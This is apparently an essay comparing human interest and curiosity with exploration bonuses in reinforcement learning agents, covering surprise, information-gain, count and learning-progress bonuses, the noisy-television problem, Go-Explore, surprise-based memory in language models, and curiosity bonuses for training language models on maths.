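| Looks so far | Surprise, always heads | Latest fall in surprise, always heads | Surprise, fair coin | Expected information gain, fair coin | Count bonus, either coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
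| 2 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.152 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

Reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of rewards, so the total bonus from each coin matters most. An agent that looks a hundred times at the coin that always lands heads gets 6.7 bits of surprise in total. If it looks a hundred times at the fair coin and sees fifty heads, it gets 103 bits. An agent that learns from a surprise bonus alone will therefore end up watching the fair coin.

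### Why noise holds the agent

Murphy gives the general reason. Let $p$ be the true probabilities and $q$ the agent's. The average surprise is then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log_2 q] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the randomness of the source, and the second is the error in the agent's model of it. Learning reduces only the second. For the fair coin, the first term is 1 bit, so the average surprise can't fall below 1 bit however long the agent watches. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

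*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* similarly splits the surprise of a single observation into Bayesian surprise and remaining uncertainty. It treats habituation, people's weakening response to something they meet repeatedly, as a fall in Bayesian surprise. On that account, the response that fades in people is closer to an information-gain bonus than to a surprise bonus.

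Rewarding the agent only for the second term in Murphy's equation would fix the problem, but the agent would need to know the true probabilities to calculate it. Information gain can be calculated from the agent's own beliefs alone. A practical version trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If all the models have learned that a coin is fair, their predictions match, and the agent gets no reward for another toss.

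Another remedy keeps the surprise bonus but changes what the agent predicts. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns to guess which action the agent took from what the agent saw before and after, and so picks out features of the world that the agent can affect. The agent earns a bonus only for failing to predict those features, so static unrelated to its actions adds no bonus. This may not help if the agent is holding the remote control, because its button presses then change the noise.

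Achiam and Sastry defend the surprise bonus on practical grounds. They argue that the agent starts seeking noise in earnest only once it has learned nearly everything else, and by then it may have found the task reward. This is a fair argument if unfamiliar places are much more surprising than the noise, as they would be if the only noise were a coin flip. It may not hold if the noise is a screen full of static, which can be more surprising than any new room.

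Counting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The count bonus in the table falls equally fast for both coins because the agent counts how many times it has looked at each one. If it watched static on a television and kept a separate count for each distinct picture, every frame would be new and the bonus wouldn't fall.

### How quickly the bonus fades

For the fair coin, expected information gain falls roughly as $0.72/n$ after $n$ tosses. This is a special case of a result by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. When an observer has to learn $K$ unknown numbers, the total information it gathers about them grows as $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 n$. The expected gain from one more observation is the slope of that curve:

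$$\frac{K}{2n \ln 2} \approx \frac{0.72\,K}{n}$$

A coin has one unknown number, its bias. A subject with fifty unknown numbers would still offer fifty times as much to learn per observation as the coin after the same number of observations. This fits the difference between noughts and crosses and chess, although chess players don't learn by estimating a fixed list of numbers. Bialek and colleagues mention a senior colleague who took their law of diminishing returns as an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert.

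Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus falls to zero with enough data, even in a noisy world, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the agent allows for. They also derive how fast. With $d$ inputs and a smoothness of $\alpha$ for the relation the agent is learning, the bonus shrinks as

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data with one input and 4,096 times as much with ten. Choosing observations well can reduce the data needed, but an agent in a complicated world may effectively never run out of bonus.

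Linke and colleagues found that whether a bonus fades also depends on how the agent learns. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for any change in its estimate of how often the fair coin lands heads. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, a toss will move an estimate of 0.5 by 0.05 however many tosses came before, and the bonus never stops. Under Laplace's rule, each toss moves the estimate less than the one before, and after a hundred tosses the change is about 0.005. In Linke and colleagues' experiments, simple bonuses for the amount of learning worked well if the learners were "introspective", meaning that they reduced their own updates when they could make no progress.

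A bonus can also fade too early. In one of Achiam and Sastry's simplest simulated tasks, the model soon stopped changing, so the learning-progress bonus fell to exactly zero and the agent performed poorly.

### When seeking information leads to exploration

An agent that ignores noise may still find out less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines this with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play leaves the display on, with random digits and colours that respond to the agent's buttons, but never gives the answer. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It also knows the display's random rule from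 the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

Inspection is more informative than playing. An agent that inspected could toss coins, apply the known rule, and produce a record just like the one it would have collected by playing. An agent that played can't work out what inspection would have told it, because the alarm may still ring however long it has been silent. Any method of guessing whether it ever rings will be wrong at least half the time either in the world where the alarm never rings or in one where it rings after the guess.

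Viteri and colleagues worked out which policies earn the largest possible bonus. With a surprise bonus, every such policy skips the inspection because the display keeps producing surprise forever. The same is true of a count bonus if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps, since the active display keeps producing a wider range of observations. It is also true of empowerment, which rewards the agent for how much its actions influence what it will observe. Poor training can't explain these failures, because the policies are the best possible ones for the bonus. The results don't show how often a real learning algorithm would arrive at such a policy.

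Information gain does better. An agent that maximizes it inspects the machine if it adds up its gains over any fixed number of steps, or if it values later gains less than earlier ones. But if it counts all gains equally over unlimited time, it has no reason to prefer either mode. With the probabilities Viteri and colleagues chose, the agent begins with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and both modes eventually remove those 2 bits on average. After a long silence, an alarm is still possible but so improbable that almost no uncertainty is left.

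This tie cannot occur if there are only finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total information gain. A policy explores strictly better than another if its record can be used in place of the other's, but not vice versa.

The result extends to some infinite sets of worlds. Again the agent must give every world some probability, and its initial uncertainty must be finite. The set must also include its own limits, so if worlds in the set come ever closer to some world, that world must be in the set too. The alarm machine doesn't meet this last condition. Worlds with later and later alarms approach one in which inspection indicates that an alarm will sound but none ever does, and the description of the machine rules that world out.

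How the agent measures a change in belief matters too. In another of their examples, one option reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Information gain is higher for the first option, at 4 bits against 3. But if the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds, revealing everything at once earns 1.875, while each of the three separate steps earns 1, for a total of 3. This bonus therefore favours the second option, even though the agent learns less from it.

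### From the bonus to behaviour

An ordinary exploration bonus has no effect on the action that earns it. In the row of rooms, the agent opens the door before its learning algorithm computes the bonus. The bonus then changes the value estimate and the policy, so it affects only the agent's later choices.

Linke and colleagues used a rule that shows how small such an adjustment can be. The agent keeps a number for each action, its preference, and changes the preference for the action it took by

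learning rate × (bonus − average bonus so far) × (1 − probability of that action)

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two doors, its learning rate is 0.1, and the average bonus is 0.5. If it receives a bonus of 1, its preference for the chosen door rises by 0.025 and its preference for the other door falls by the same amount. Its probability of choosing the same door again rises from 50% to 51.2%. A bonus of 0.5 would have changed neither preference, because it equals the average.

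In the training loop that Achiam and Sastry describe, the agent acts for a while under its current policy, and only then does the algorithm compute bonuses for what the agent encountered. The algorithm then updates the policy and the prediction model. The policy needs only the current situation to choose an action, so an engineer could delete the prediction model after training. Nothing could then compute a bonus, but the agent would behave exactly as before.

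Human interest seems to act faster than this. In the trivia experiment, curious people looked sooner towards where the answer would appear, though they had only just read the question. A trained agent could do something similar if earlier training had taught its policy to recognize situations that tend to be worth exploring. It would then be acting on what it learned from past bonuses, without needing a bonus at that moment.

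The same delay makes the agent slow to leave a room it has mastered. Suppose its value estimate for the room is 0.8, the bonus there has just dropped to zero, and nothing beyond the room offers any reward. With a learning rate of one half, the estimate falls to 0.4 after one more visit, 0.2 after two and 0.1 after three. The agent therefore has to return several times without getting a bonus before it stops going. If training ends before then, the policy may keep sending it there indefinitely.

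Some agents do compute a bonus when they choose. In a method that Murphy describes, the agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions it has seldom tried, then takes the action with the highest total. Others plan ahead. Caron and colleagues note that an agent can calculate actual information gain only "in retrospect", but can calculate expected gain for actions it has merely imagined. Their agent uses these expected gains to train its policy, but a planner could also use them to choose its next action. An agent like that has a state that responds to what it doesn't yet know and guides what it does now, which is more like momentary interest than a policy left over from training.

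### Which roles the formulas can fill

With any of these formulas, the bonus fills the approach part of interest's role through ordinary reward learning, as it did in the row of rooms. The formulas differ in which unfamiliar things the agent approaches and in whether it also approaches noise.

The bonuses differ more in whether they fade. A surprise bonus fades for a coin that always lands heads but never for a fair coin. Information gain and learning progress can fade for both if the learner is suitable, and a count bonus fades for anything the agent can recognize as a repeat. With these bonuses, reward learning alone can fill the role, at least while training continues.

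None of the formulas has a term for memory. Achiam and Sastry's agent discards its oldest stored experiences first, however large a bonus they earned. A bonus can still indirectly affect what the agent learns, because the agent spends more time where it earns the bonus and so collects more experience there. But in the trivia experiments, people saw both the answers they were curious about and the ones they weren't, and they tended to remember more of the former. An agent would need another component to favor high-bonus experiences in memory in this way.

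The formulas also have no term for persistence. Value estimates produce some of it, because an agent that expects a large bonus in room 10 will cross nine dull rooms to get it. But a learning-progress bonus disappears as soon as progress stalls, which is when a person has to persist. Hidi and Renninger's geologist can keep working through months of frustration, while an agent with only this bonus would gradually learn to do something else.

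Every formula scores an observation after the agent has received it, so a bonus can teach an agent where to look if looking is one of its actions, as it was with the two coins, but not how to divide its attention within a single image.

### The ability to understand

Surprise corresponds fairly well to the first of Silvia's two judgements, that a thing is new or complex, but has nothing to do with the second, that one can understand it. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, notes that theorists in many fields have held that people are interested in things that are just beyond what they already know but still make sense. Learning progress fits this view better than surprise does, because an agent makes little progress on what it has mastered or on what it can't learn.

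Making progress is still different from judging that one could make progress. A clue was enough to raise interest in Silvia's difficult poem, but a standard learning-progress bonus would rise only after the agent's predictions of the poem had begun to improve. Oudeyer describes robots that come closer to making this judgement, because they choose which goals to practise by how much progress they expect. But with an entirely new kind of goal, a robot may have no basis for that expectation until it has tried the goal.

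Expected information gain is also forward-looking, but it only covers hypotheses the agent can consider. Suppose a third coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Most people would spot the pattern within a dozen tosses. The agent that predicts by Laplace's rule never will, because it only counts heads and assumes that order doesn't matter. Its surprise stays at about 1 bit per toss, and its expected information gain falls just as it did for the fair coin. By the hundredth toss it expects to learn almost nothing more, even though it hasn't found the pattern.

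A low information-gain bonus can therefore mean either that the agent has mastered something or that it cannot learn it. People tend to be bored in the first case and confused in the second, and a confused person may ask for help or look for a clue. The agent gets the same small bonus in both cases, and nothing in the formula would lead it to look for a better set of hypotheses.

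## What experiments with trained agents show

A formula determines what earns a bonus, but the agent has to learn a policy from that bonus with limited experience, and engineers usually replace the formula's exact quantities with estimates. As a result, some bonuses that seem sound in theory have worked badly in trained agents, and the surprise bonus, which seems hopeless in a noisy world, has worked better than one might expect.

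### Approach

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested what an agent can learn when its only reward is a bonus for surprise. Most of their 54 simulated environments were Atari video games. The agents saw the screen and chose the moves, but their learning algorithm never received the score, which the researchers used only afterwards to measure how well the agents had played.

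They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm. An agent that collects a bonus at every step might otherwise learn to stay alive just because death ends the bonuses. Now losing all its lives only took the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there gave them little bonus.

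The best version of the bonus measured the agent's error in predicting features of the screen that its own actions affected. Agents with this bonus outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated. The agent got its bonus from the new patterns and scored points as a side effect. In Super Mario Bros., a version trained on many copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When bonus-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

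The scores are an imperfect measure of exploration. Game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go, so an agent that seeks new things will often score well without trying to. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents scored worse than random play.

A nine-room maze provides cleaner evidence. The only task reward was a 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with the task reward alone never reached that room, while agents that also had the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The maze is much like the row of twenty rooms. The bonus was the only difference between the agents, so it fills the approach role, through ordinary reward learning.

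The agents in the maze faced no penalty for exploring, unlike Hsee and Ruan's students, who risked electric shocks. If an engineer added a penalty to the task reward, the weight $\beta$ would help determine how large a penalty the agent accepts for a given bonus.

### Fading and the noisy television

The agents avoided the start of each game, which suggests that the bonus also faded as it should, at least in games with little randomness. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed it to a random channel, so the agent could keep earning a surprise bonus by changing channels.

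The television slowed learning drastically. Predicting only the features that the agent could affect didn't prevent this, because the agent itself changed the channel. In some runs, though, the agent eventually learned to reach the goal every time. These agents still had the task reward, so the experiment shows that noise can badly delay an agent, but not how long it would occupy one that had no other reward. Animals can be attracted to noise too. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that mice enjoy highly variable sensory stimuli whether or not they learn from them.

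Later researchers have mostly tried to reward the agent for what it can still learn. Hou and colleagues tested their learning-progress bonus on noisy images of handwritten digits, in a 3D maze and in Atari games. Compared with the other bonuses they tested, it settled down faster, led the agent to explore more of the maze, and brought in more task reward in Atari. Several of the other methods eventually escaped the noise, but only after wasting a lot of early experience on it. In 2025, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

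In theory, an information-gain bonus should not reward noise, but an agent has to estimate the gain. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents with such a bonus explored their whole environment, but were slower in random environments because their estimates counted some of the noise as learnable. Agents with a novelty bonus could get stuck going back and forth among a few states.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will be left once the agent's model has learned all it can. The bonus is

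$$\text{bonus} = \text{current error} - \text{critic's estimate of the error that will remain}$$

Suppose the model's prediction error is 9 for a screen of static and 6 for an unfamiliar corridor, and the critic estimates that an error of 9 will remain for the static and 1 for the corridor. The agent's bonus is the difference, which is 0 for the static and 5 for the corridor. A bonus based on prediction error alone would have sent the agent to the static, because the error there is larger.

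The critic's task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. It can also apply what it learned from one situation to similar ones. This makes the bonus closer to Silvia's second judgement, that one is able to understand a thing, than a bonus given only after progress has happened. But it has the same limitation as the agent that couldn't see the pattern in an alternating coin. If the agent's model is too simple to learn something, the critic learns to treat the remaining error as noise, and the agent no longer gets a bonus for exploring it. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as a sensible use of a limited model.

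On a small grid containing both learnable and random squares, their agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents with bonuses for prediction error, visit counts or unfamiliarity measured by Random Network Distillation. They chose a very simple world so that only the bonus could explain the difference, and they left out methods that need several models.

Several bonuses fade for noise as well as for mastered material, and they outperform other bonuses in the noisy environments where people have tested them. However, each bonus's inventors ran the tests in which it did best, and a grid or maze with one source of noise is much simpler than an ordinary street. I think the better bonuses fill the part of interest's role that depends on fading while training continues, and a surprise bonus fills it only partly.

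Engineers can also make any bonus fade by reducing its weight on a schedule, as Caron and colleagues mention. This reduces the attraction of everything at once, including things the agent has never seen, so it doesn't serve the same function as fading interest in people.

### Attention

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, built an agent that can only look around. It sits in the middle of a simulated room and can stay still or turn left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees. Something different happens in each quarter of the room, and the agent can see at most one of these things at a time.

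The agent looks at plain spheres that differ only in how they move. In the mixed room, one quarter has a sphere that stays still, another has one that moves back and forth, a third has one that moves at random, and the last has one that behaves more like an animal or a person. This lifelike sphere might chase another sphere, imitate one, travel between objects, or play peekaboo. In peekaboo, it hides when the agent stares at it, starts peeking out if the agent keeps staring, and comes back into the open when the agent looks away. Each of these four behaviours has a regular version and a more random one. A second room has the lifelike behaviour in one quarter and random movement in the other three.

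The agent learns to predict how the spheres will move. Its bonus is the difference between the errors of an old and a new version of its model, and the old version follows the new one slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that make up the model. With $\gamma$ at 0.9995, the old model moves one two-thousandth of the way towards the new one at each update, so it remains noticeably worse than the new one at anything the agent is learning, even if the learning is slow.

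Kim and colleagues compared this slow learning-progress bonus with four others and with an agent that turned at random. They counted a bonus as fixated on noise if its agent favoured the lifelike behaviour clearly less than the random agent did in the noisy room, and as indifferent if its agent divided its time about as the random agent did in the mixed room. The last two columns show how well each agent's model predicted the spheres in the end, with 1 meaning no better than the random agent's.

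| Bonus | Fixated on noise | Indifferent | Final accuracy, mixed room | Final accuracy, noisy room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, slow comparison | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| Learning progress, one update apart | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.2 | 2.46 |
| Random Network Distillation | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

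With a prediction-error bonus, the agent watched the random spheres so much that it learned less than it would have by turning its head at random. Rewarding disagreement among three models should have prevented this, but the models never settled on the same prediction for the random spheres, so the agent kept looking at them. The ordinary learning-progress bonus gave the agent hardly any guidance because it compared two versions of the model only one update apart, which were too similar.

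With the slow comparison, the agent often turned to the lifelike spheres early on, watched them for a while, and then looked at them less as its predictions became accurate. Kim and colleagues had not programmed it to prefer lifelike movement. In a pilot study, twelve adults wearing eye trackers also preferred to watch robotic balls that moved in a lifelike way, but the researchers say the pilot is too limited to show which bonus describes people best.

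The size of the advantage is uncertain. The performance plots use the best five of ten runs for each bonus, which may make an unreliable bonus look better than it is. The agent also received the positions of the visible spheres directly, so it didn't have to find them in an image. But the pattern of what the agents looked at is clear, and the bonus is what differed between them. Other researchers still use the method, and *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* includes it among seven curiosity bonuses for a study of fruit flies.

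The bonus could direct the agent's gaze because turning was one of the agent's actions. When the agent turned towards the chasing spheres and the bonus was high, ordinary reward learning made that turn more likely next time. If the agent had seen the whole room at once, every turn would have brought the same observations and the same bonus, so the bonus would not have made one turn more likely than another.

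Training can also change which parts of an image an agent's policy relies on, but these are the parts that help it choose rewarding actions, and they may have little to do with what the agent has yet to learn. People can pick out one interesting detail in a scene without moving. Exploration bonuses therefore fill the attention role when looking is one of the agent's actions, but not within a single view. An engineer could extend the role to single views by making the choice of which part of an image to process in detail one of the agent's actions.

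### Persistence

The agents in the nine-room maze kept going through familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones, so a bonus can produce some persistence. It can also make an agent permanently abandon a promising place, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call detachment in *First return, then explore*.

An agent might start between two long corridors. It explores forty steps of the left one, using up the bonus as it goes. Then a few random moves take it into the right corridor, where everything is new, and it spends the next thousand runs there. As its neural network learns about the right corridor, it gradually loses the moves that led down the left one. Once the right corridor is exhausted, the unexplored end of the left corridor would still give a full bonus, but the forty steps leading to it now give almost none, so the agent has to find its way through them by luck.

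Ecoffet and colleagues argue that even if the bonus grew back over time, the agent could keep losing track of the same corridor in the same way, endlessly.

They describe a second problem, derailment, in which the agent's random exploratory moves stop it from returning to places it has already reached. Suppose reaching a distant ledge takes 100 correct moves, the agent makes a random move 5% of the time, and any random move ruins the attempt. The agent will reach the ledge in about one attempt in 170, even if it has learned the route perfectly.

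Their remedy, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has visited and how it got to each. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens that then look alike as one place. The algorithm picks a promising place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores, often with random moves. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats. The original paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), likens this to turning on the lights in one room of a house, then in the rooms next to it, until the whole house is lit.

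In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human player. In Pitfall, it scored 6,954, while earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

Part of the advantage came from restoring saved copies of the game, which let the agent return to a place instantly, as someone exploring a real cave can't. But another version had to play its way back using a trained policy, and it still averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge when given some extra information about rooms and positions.

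An experiment with a simulated robot arm compares Go-Explore more directly with a bonus. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, and was rewarded only for succeeding. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent that had a count bonus and divided the world into places in the same way found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore had used for exploring.

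Ecoffet and colleagues examined where the count-bonus agent failed. In all 20 runs, the arm touched the object and gripped it from both sides at least once. But in 18 runs it reached the grip at most a tenth as often as the touch, even though gripping was often among the least visited states and so earned some of the highest bonuses. The agent had found the next step and was rewarded for repeating it, but couldn't do so reliably, which is evidence of derailment. The paper also describes a plausible mechanism for detachment and a successful remedy, but no experiment that isolates detachment.

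Exploration bonuses thus fill interest's role in persistence with the help of an added mechanism, which accounts for most of the persistence. Go-Explore's archive keeps a place available for another try even after a hundred tries have led nowhere, by which point a learning-progress bonus would have disappeared. The archive does this without an exploration bonus. Interest seems to be part of what brings people back to a difficult problem, and nothing in the archive plays that part.

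### Memory

An engineer can add a rule that makes an agent train more often on surprising episodes from its stored experience. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes one such rule for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world. The rule gives priority to episodes that Dreamer has trained on least often or that its model predicts worst. With this rule, Dreamer adapted much faster when its surroundings changed. An agent that picks stored episodes at random may take a long time to come across the few that show the change.

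The model's error can set both the size of a bonus and the priority the rule gives an episode, but the bonus and the rule are separate components. If an engineer removed the bonus and kept the rule, the agent would learn most from the surprising things it happened to meet, without seeking them out.

An older method, prioritized experience replay, makes the connection a little closer. It favors episodes where the agent's value estimates were furthest off. If the bonus is part of the reward, an unexpectedly large bonus makes an episode more likely to be replayed. Suppose the agent estimated a room's value at 0.2, then received a bonus of 1 there and no later reward. The error is 0.8, so the episode gets a high priority. If the agent had already estimated 1, the error would be zero and the same bonus would not raise the episode's priority.

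This resembles Hirsch and colleagues' finding that people remembered more of the answers that were better than expected. But the usual version of the replay method ignores the direction of the error, so it would favour disappointing episodes just as much.

Surprise also determines what some recent memory systems for language models store. *Titans* (2025) describes a memory module that keeps learning while the model is in use. The module measures how surprising a new piece of text is by how much its own settings would have to change to fit it, as given by the slope of its error. Suppose a module has a single setting, $w$, currently 0.5, and uses squared error. If $w = 0.6$ fits a new item best, the slope has a size of 0.2. If $w = 2$ fits best, the size is 3, so at the same learning rate the second item changes the memory fifteen times as much. The module also lets old material decay to make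 room.

*ATLAS* (2025) points out that judging each item by its own surprise can miss much of a long event worth remembering, because most of it stops being surprising once it is under way. Titans deals with this partly by carrying over some surprise from earlier inputs, while ATLAS measures surprise across a whole stretch of text. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) instead writes new concepts once into a separate store, so that later learning can't overwrite them.

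Such modules help, but their gains are uneven. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans from its published description because the original code wasn't public. Their version did not always beat established models, partly because of how it divides text into chunks, but adding the memory module consistently improved on using attention alone.

None of these language models gets a reward for finding surprising text. They have something like interest's effect on memory but not its effect on approach, while the agents in Burda's Atari games had the effect on approach but not the one on memory. In people, the same state seems to produce both. The added memory module also fills only part of interest's role in memory. *ATLAS* notes that what the module has learned typically doesn't carry over once it is cleared for a new text, whereas people in the trivia experiments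 could still recall answers a week later.

### A curious agent without a bonus

Some researchers think that a bonus is the wrong starting point. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who stays up late to finish a novel, then goes straight back to a favourite corner bookshop for another. The reader doesn't buy the same novel again because they know how it ends, whereas a reward attached to the last page would send them back to that page.

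They call curiosity of this kind specific curiosity, and argue that it has five properties:

1. Directedness: a curious person takes steps towards the particular thing they know they don't know.
2. Cessation when satisfied: the curiosity ends as soon as they find out.
3. Voluntary exposure: people seek out things that will make them curious, such as puzzles and mystery novels.
4. Transience: curiosity ends if something else takes the person's attention.
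5. Coherent long-term learning: over time, curiosity leads people to questions that connect with what they already know, probably through their enduring interests.

The evidence for the five properties is uneven. Trivia experiments support directedness, since people will pay, wait or open an envelope to get an answer. Ady and colleagues found little direct evidence for cessation, though in one experiment people who saw only a blurred picture reported stronger curiosity than people who saw the clear version afterwards. For transience, they cite a study in which people made less effort to get a puzzle's solution if it was offered a day later.

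Voluntary exposure fits the experimental findings least well. In four experiments by Bowen Ruan and colleagues, most participants chose not to be teased with missing information and then told it. Ady and colleagues suggest that people may have to learn to seek out this experience through repeated good experiences with one kind of puzzle, and the experimental task was new to the participants. The popularity of mystery novels makes that explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it in those experiments.

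Their main objection is that bonuses are reactive. The agent gets a bonus for a state only after observing it, when the state is no longer new. In the row of rooms, the first bonus for room 2 makes the agent more likely to return to room 2, which it has already seen, and it must still find room 3 by chance. The bonus keeps the agent near states it hasn't seen but doesn't direct it to them.

This is a fair description of the simplest agents, but less so of agents that plan by expected information gain, which can value places they have only imagined. Ady and colleagues acknowledge such methods. A policy can also carry over to new places. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only an exploration bonus, and what it learned gave it a strong start on the second. That may show only that it had learned to run and jump, not that it had learned to prefer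 what it hadn't seen.

Ady and colleagues also object that a bonus which shrinks with every visit gives the agent no reason to go back and check whether something has changed. Dyna-Q+, an early agent, had a bonus that instead grew with the time since the last visit. Their deeper objection is that reinforcement learning depends on an agent meeting the same situation again and doing better, while a curious person is trying to change what they know. Once they learn who the murderer is in a mystery, they can't usefully return to not knowing.

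An agent built to show an alternative moves on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. It can move up, sideways or diagonally upwards, or stay put, but not down. When it goes off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The centre square is the bookshop. Whenever the agent lands there without a target, it becomes "curious", and a module selects one of nine squares near the top as the target where its curiosity will end. The agent receives no task reward or exploration bonus.

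While curious, the agent uses a temporary set of values, which are zero at the target and more negative the further away a square is. It follows them straight to the target. When it arrives, the algorithm erases them, and the agent goes back to its lasting value estimates, moving at random where these don't favour any direction. This agent stops seeking the target as soon as it gets there, whereas a bonus-driven agent has to return to a mastered room several times before its estimate of the room's value falls.

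The link between the two sets of values is a change to the usual correction of value estimates. With the agent's discount on later rewards written as $\gamma$, the correction becomes

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(\text{next}) - \left[V(\text{current}) + V_{\text{curious}}(\text{current})\right]$$

Since the temporary values are negative, subtracting them raises the lasting estimates. If all the lasting estimates are zero, the bookshop's temporary value is −3, and the learning rate is 0.01, the bookshop's estimate rises by 0.03. The estimate for a square with a temporary value of −1 rises by only 0.01, and the target's estimate doesn't change. The agent therefore comes to prefer the bookshop, which made it curious, to the places where it found its answers.

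This happened in 30 runs of 5,000 steps. The bookshop ended up with the highest value on the grid, the targets' values stayed near zero, and the agent learned to head for the bookshop from the bottom row.

The researchers then removed one property at a time. Without directedness, the agent fell into arbitrary loops and reached an average of only 1.2 targets per run, with none in nearly half the runs. Without cessation, it went to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the run. Without voluntary exposure, it still went straight to each target but found the bookshop only by chance, and it reached an average of 54.2 targets, far fewer than the complete agent. Making the temporary values positive instead of negative, so that curiosity was no longer "unpleasant", changed almost nothing.

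The agent also had trouble in a wider grid when leaving the top no longer returned it to a fixed square. In one run, it visited the bookshop only twice. It kept wandering around an area that had gained value when the agent passed through on the way to an earlier target, because its value estimates for that area fell too slowly for it to leave.

These experiments show that the first three properties can work together in a simple agent, and that this design needs all three. Ady and colleagues left out transience and coherent long-term learning, and they didn't compare their agent with one that had a bonus, because they thought the two methods had different purposes. They also wrote the hardest part by hand, the module that determines when the agent is curious and where it should go. The agent has a perfect map of the grid, so it learns nothing new about its world when it reaches the target.

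## What language-model agents add

The agents in the mazes and video games started with no knowledge, so without a bonus they often had no reason to prefer one action to another. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of people exploring and tinkering. It can act as an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes and returns the results as text. Some researchers have given these agents exploration bonuses, and others have observed what the agents do without them.

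### A bonus for unusual answers

Engineers often train language models on maths problems by having the model write several answers to each one. A program checks the answers, and the learning algorithm makes the better ones more likely. A common problem is that the model settles on a few ways of answering too early. To counter this, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), added a bonus for answers that the model itself had been unlikely to give:

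$$\text{bonus} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid \text{question and answer so far})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer in words or pieces of words, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each piece $o_t$. The bonus is 0.11 if every piece had a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if every piece had a probability of 50%. The learning algorithm multiplies the bonus by a scaling factor, caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and then applies a weight.

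Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the scaling factor is 1, the cap is 0.5 and the weight is 0.5. With the bonus, an unusual right answer scores 1.25 and a routine one 1.05, while an unusual mistake scores −0.75 and a confident one −0.95. Unusual right answers therefore get the highest reward and confident mistakes the largest penalty.

The bonus raised the average score on four sets of maths problems from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only because the engineers reduced its weight during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%. The bonus for a given answer does shrink as the model becomes more likely to give it, but evidently the engineers still needed to reduce the weight.

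The formula measures how improbable the model's own words were. It resembles a surprise bonus, but a high value doesn't mean the model failed to predict anything in the world. A pupil who got extra marks for unusual solutions might likewise try more methods even if nothing about maths had surprised her. The bonus therefore fills the approach role only in a narrow sense, by drawing the model towards answers it seldom gives.

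Dai and colleagues' second bonus comes closer to filling the role of interest. They trained several value estimates on different samples of the model's answers and rewarded the model where the estimates disagreed. These estimates predict whether the checking program will accept an answer, so the bonus does concern something outside the model. It fell steadily during training and was lower for the training problems than for unfamiliar ones, so it faded with experience. With sixteen estimates, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

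### A bonus for failed predictions

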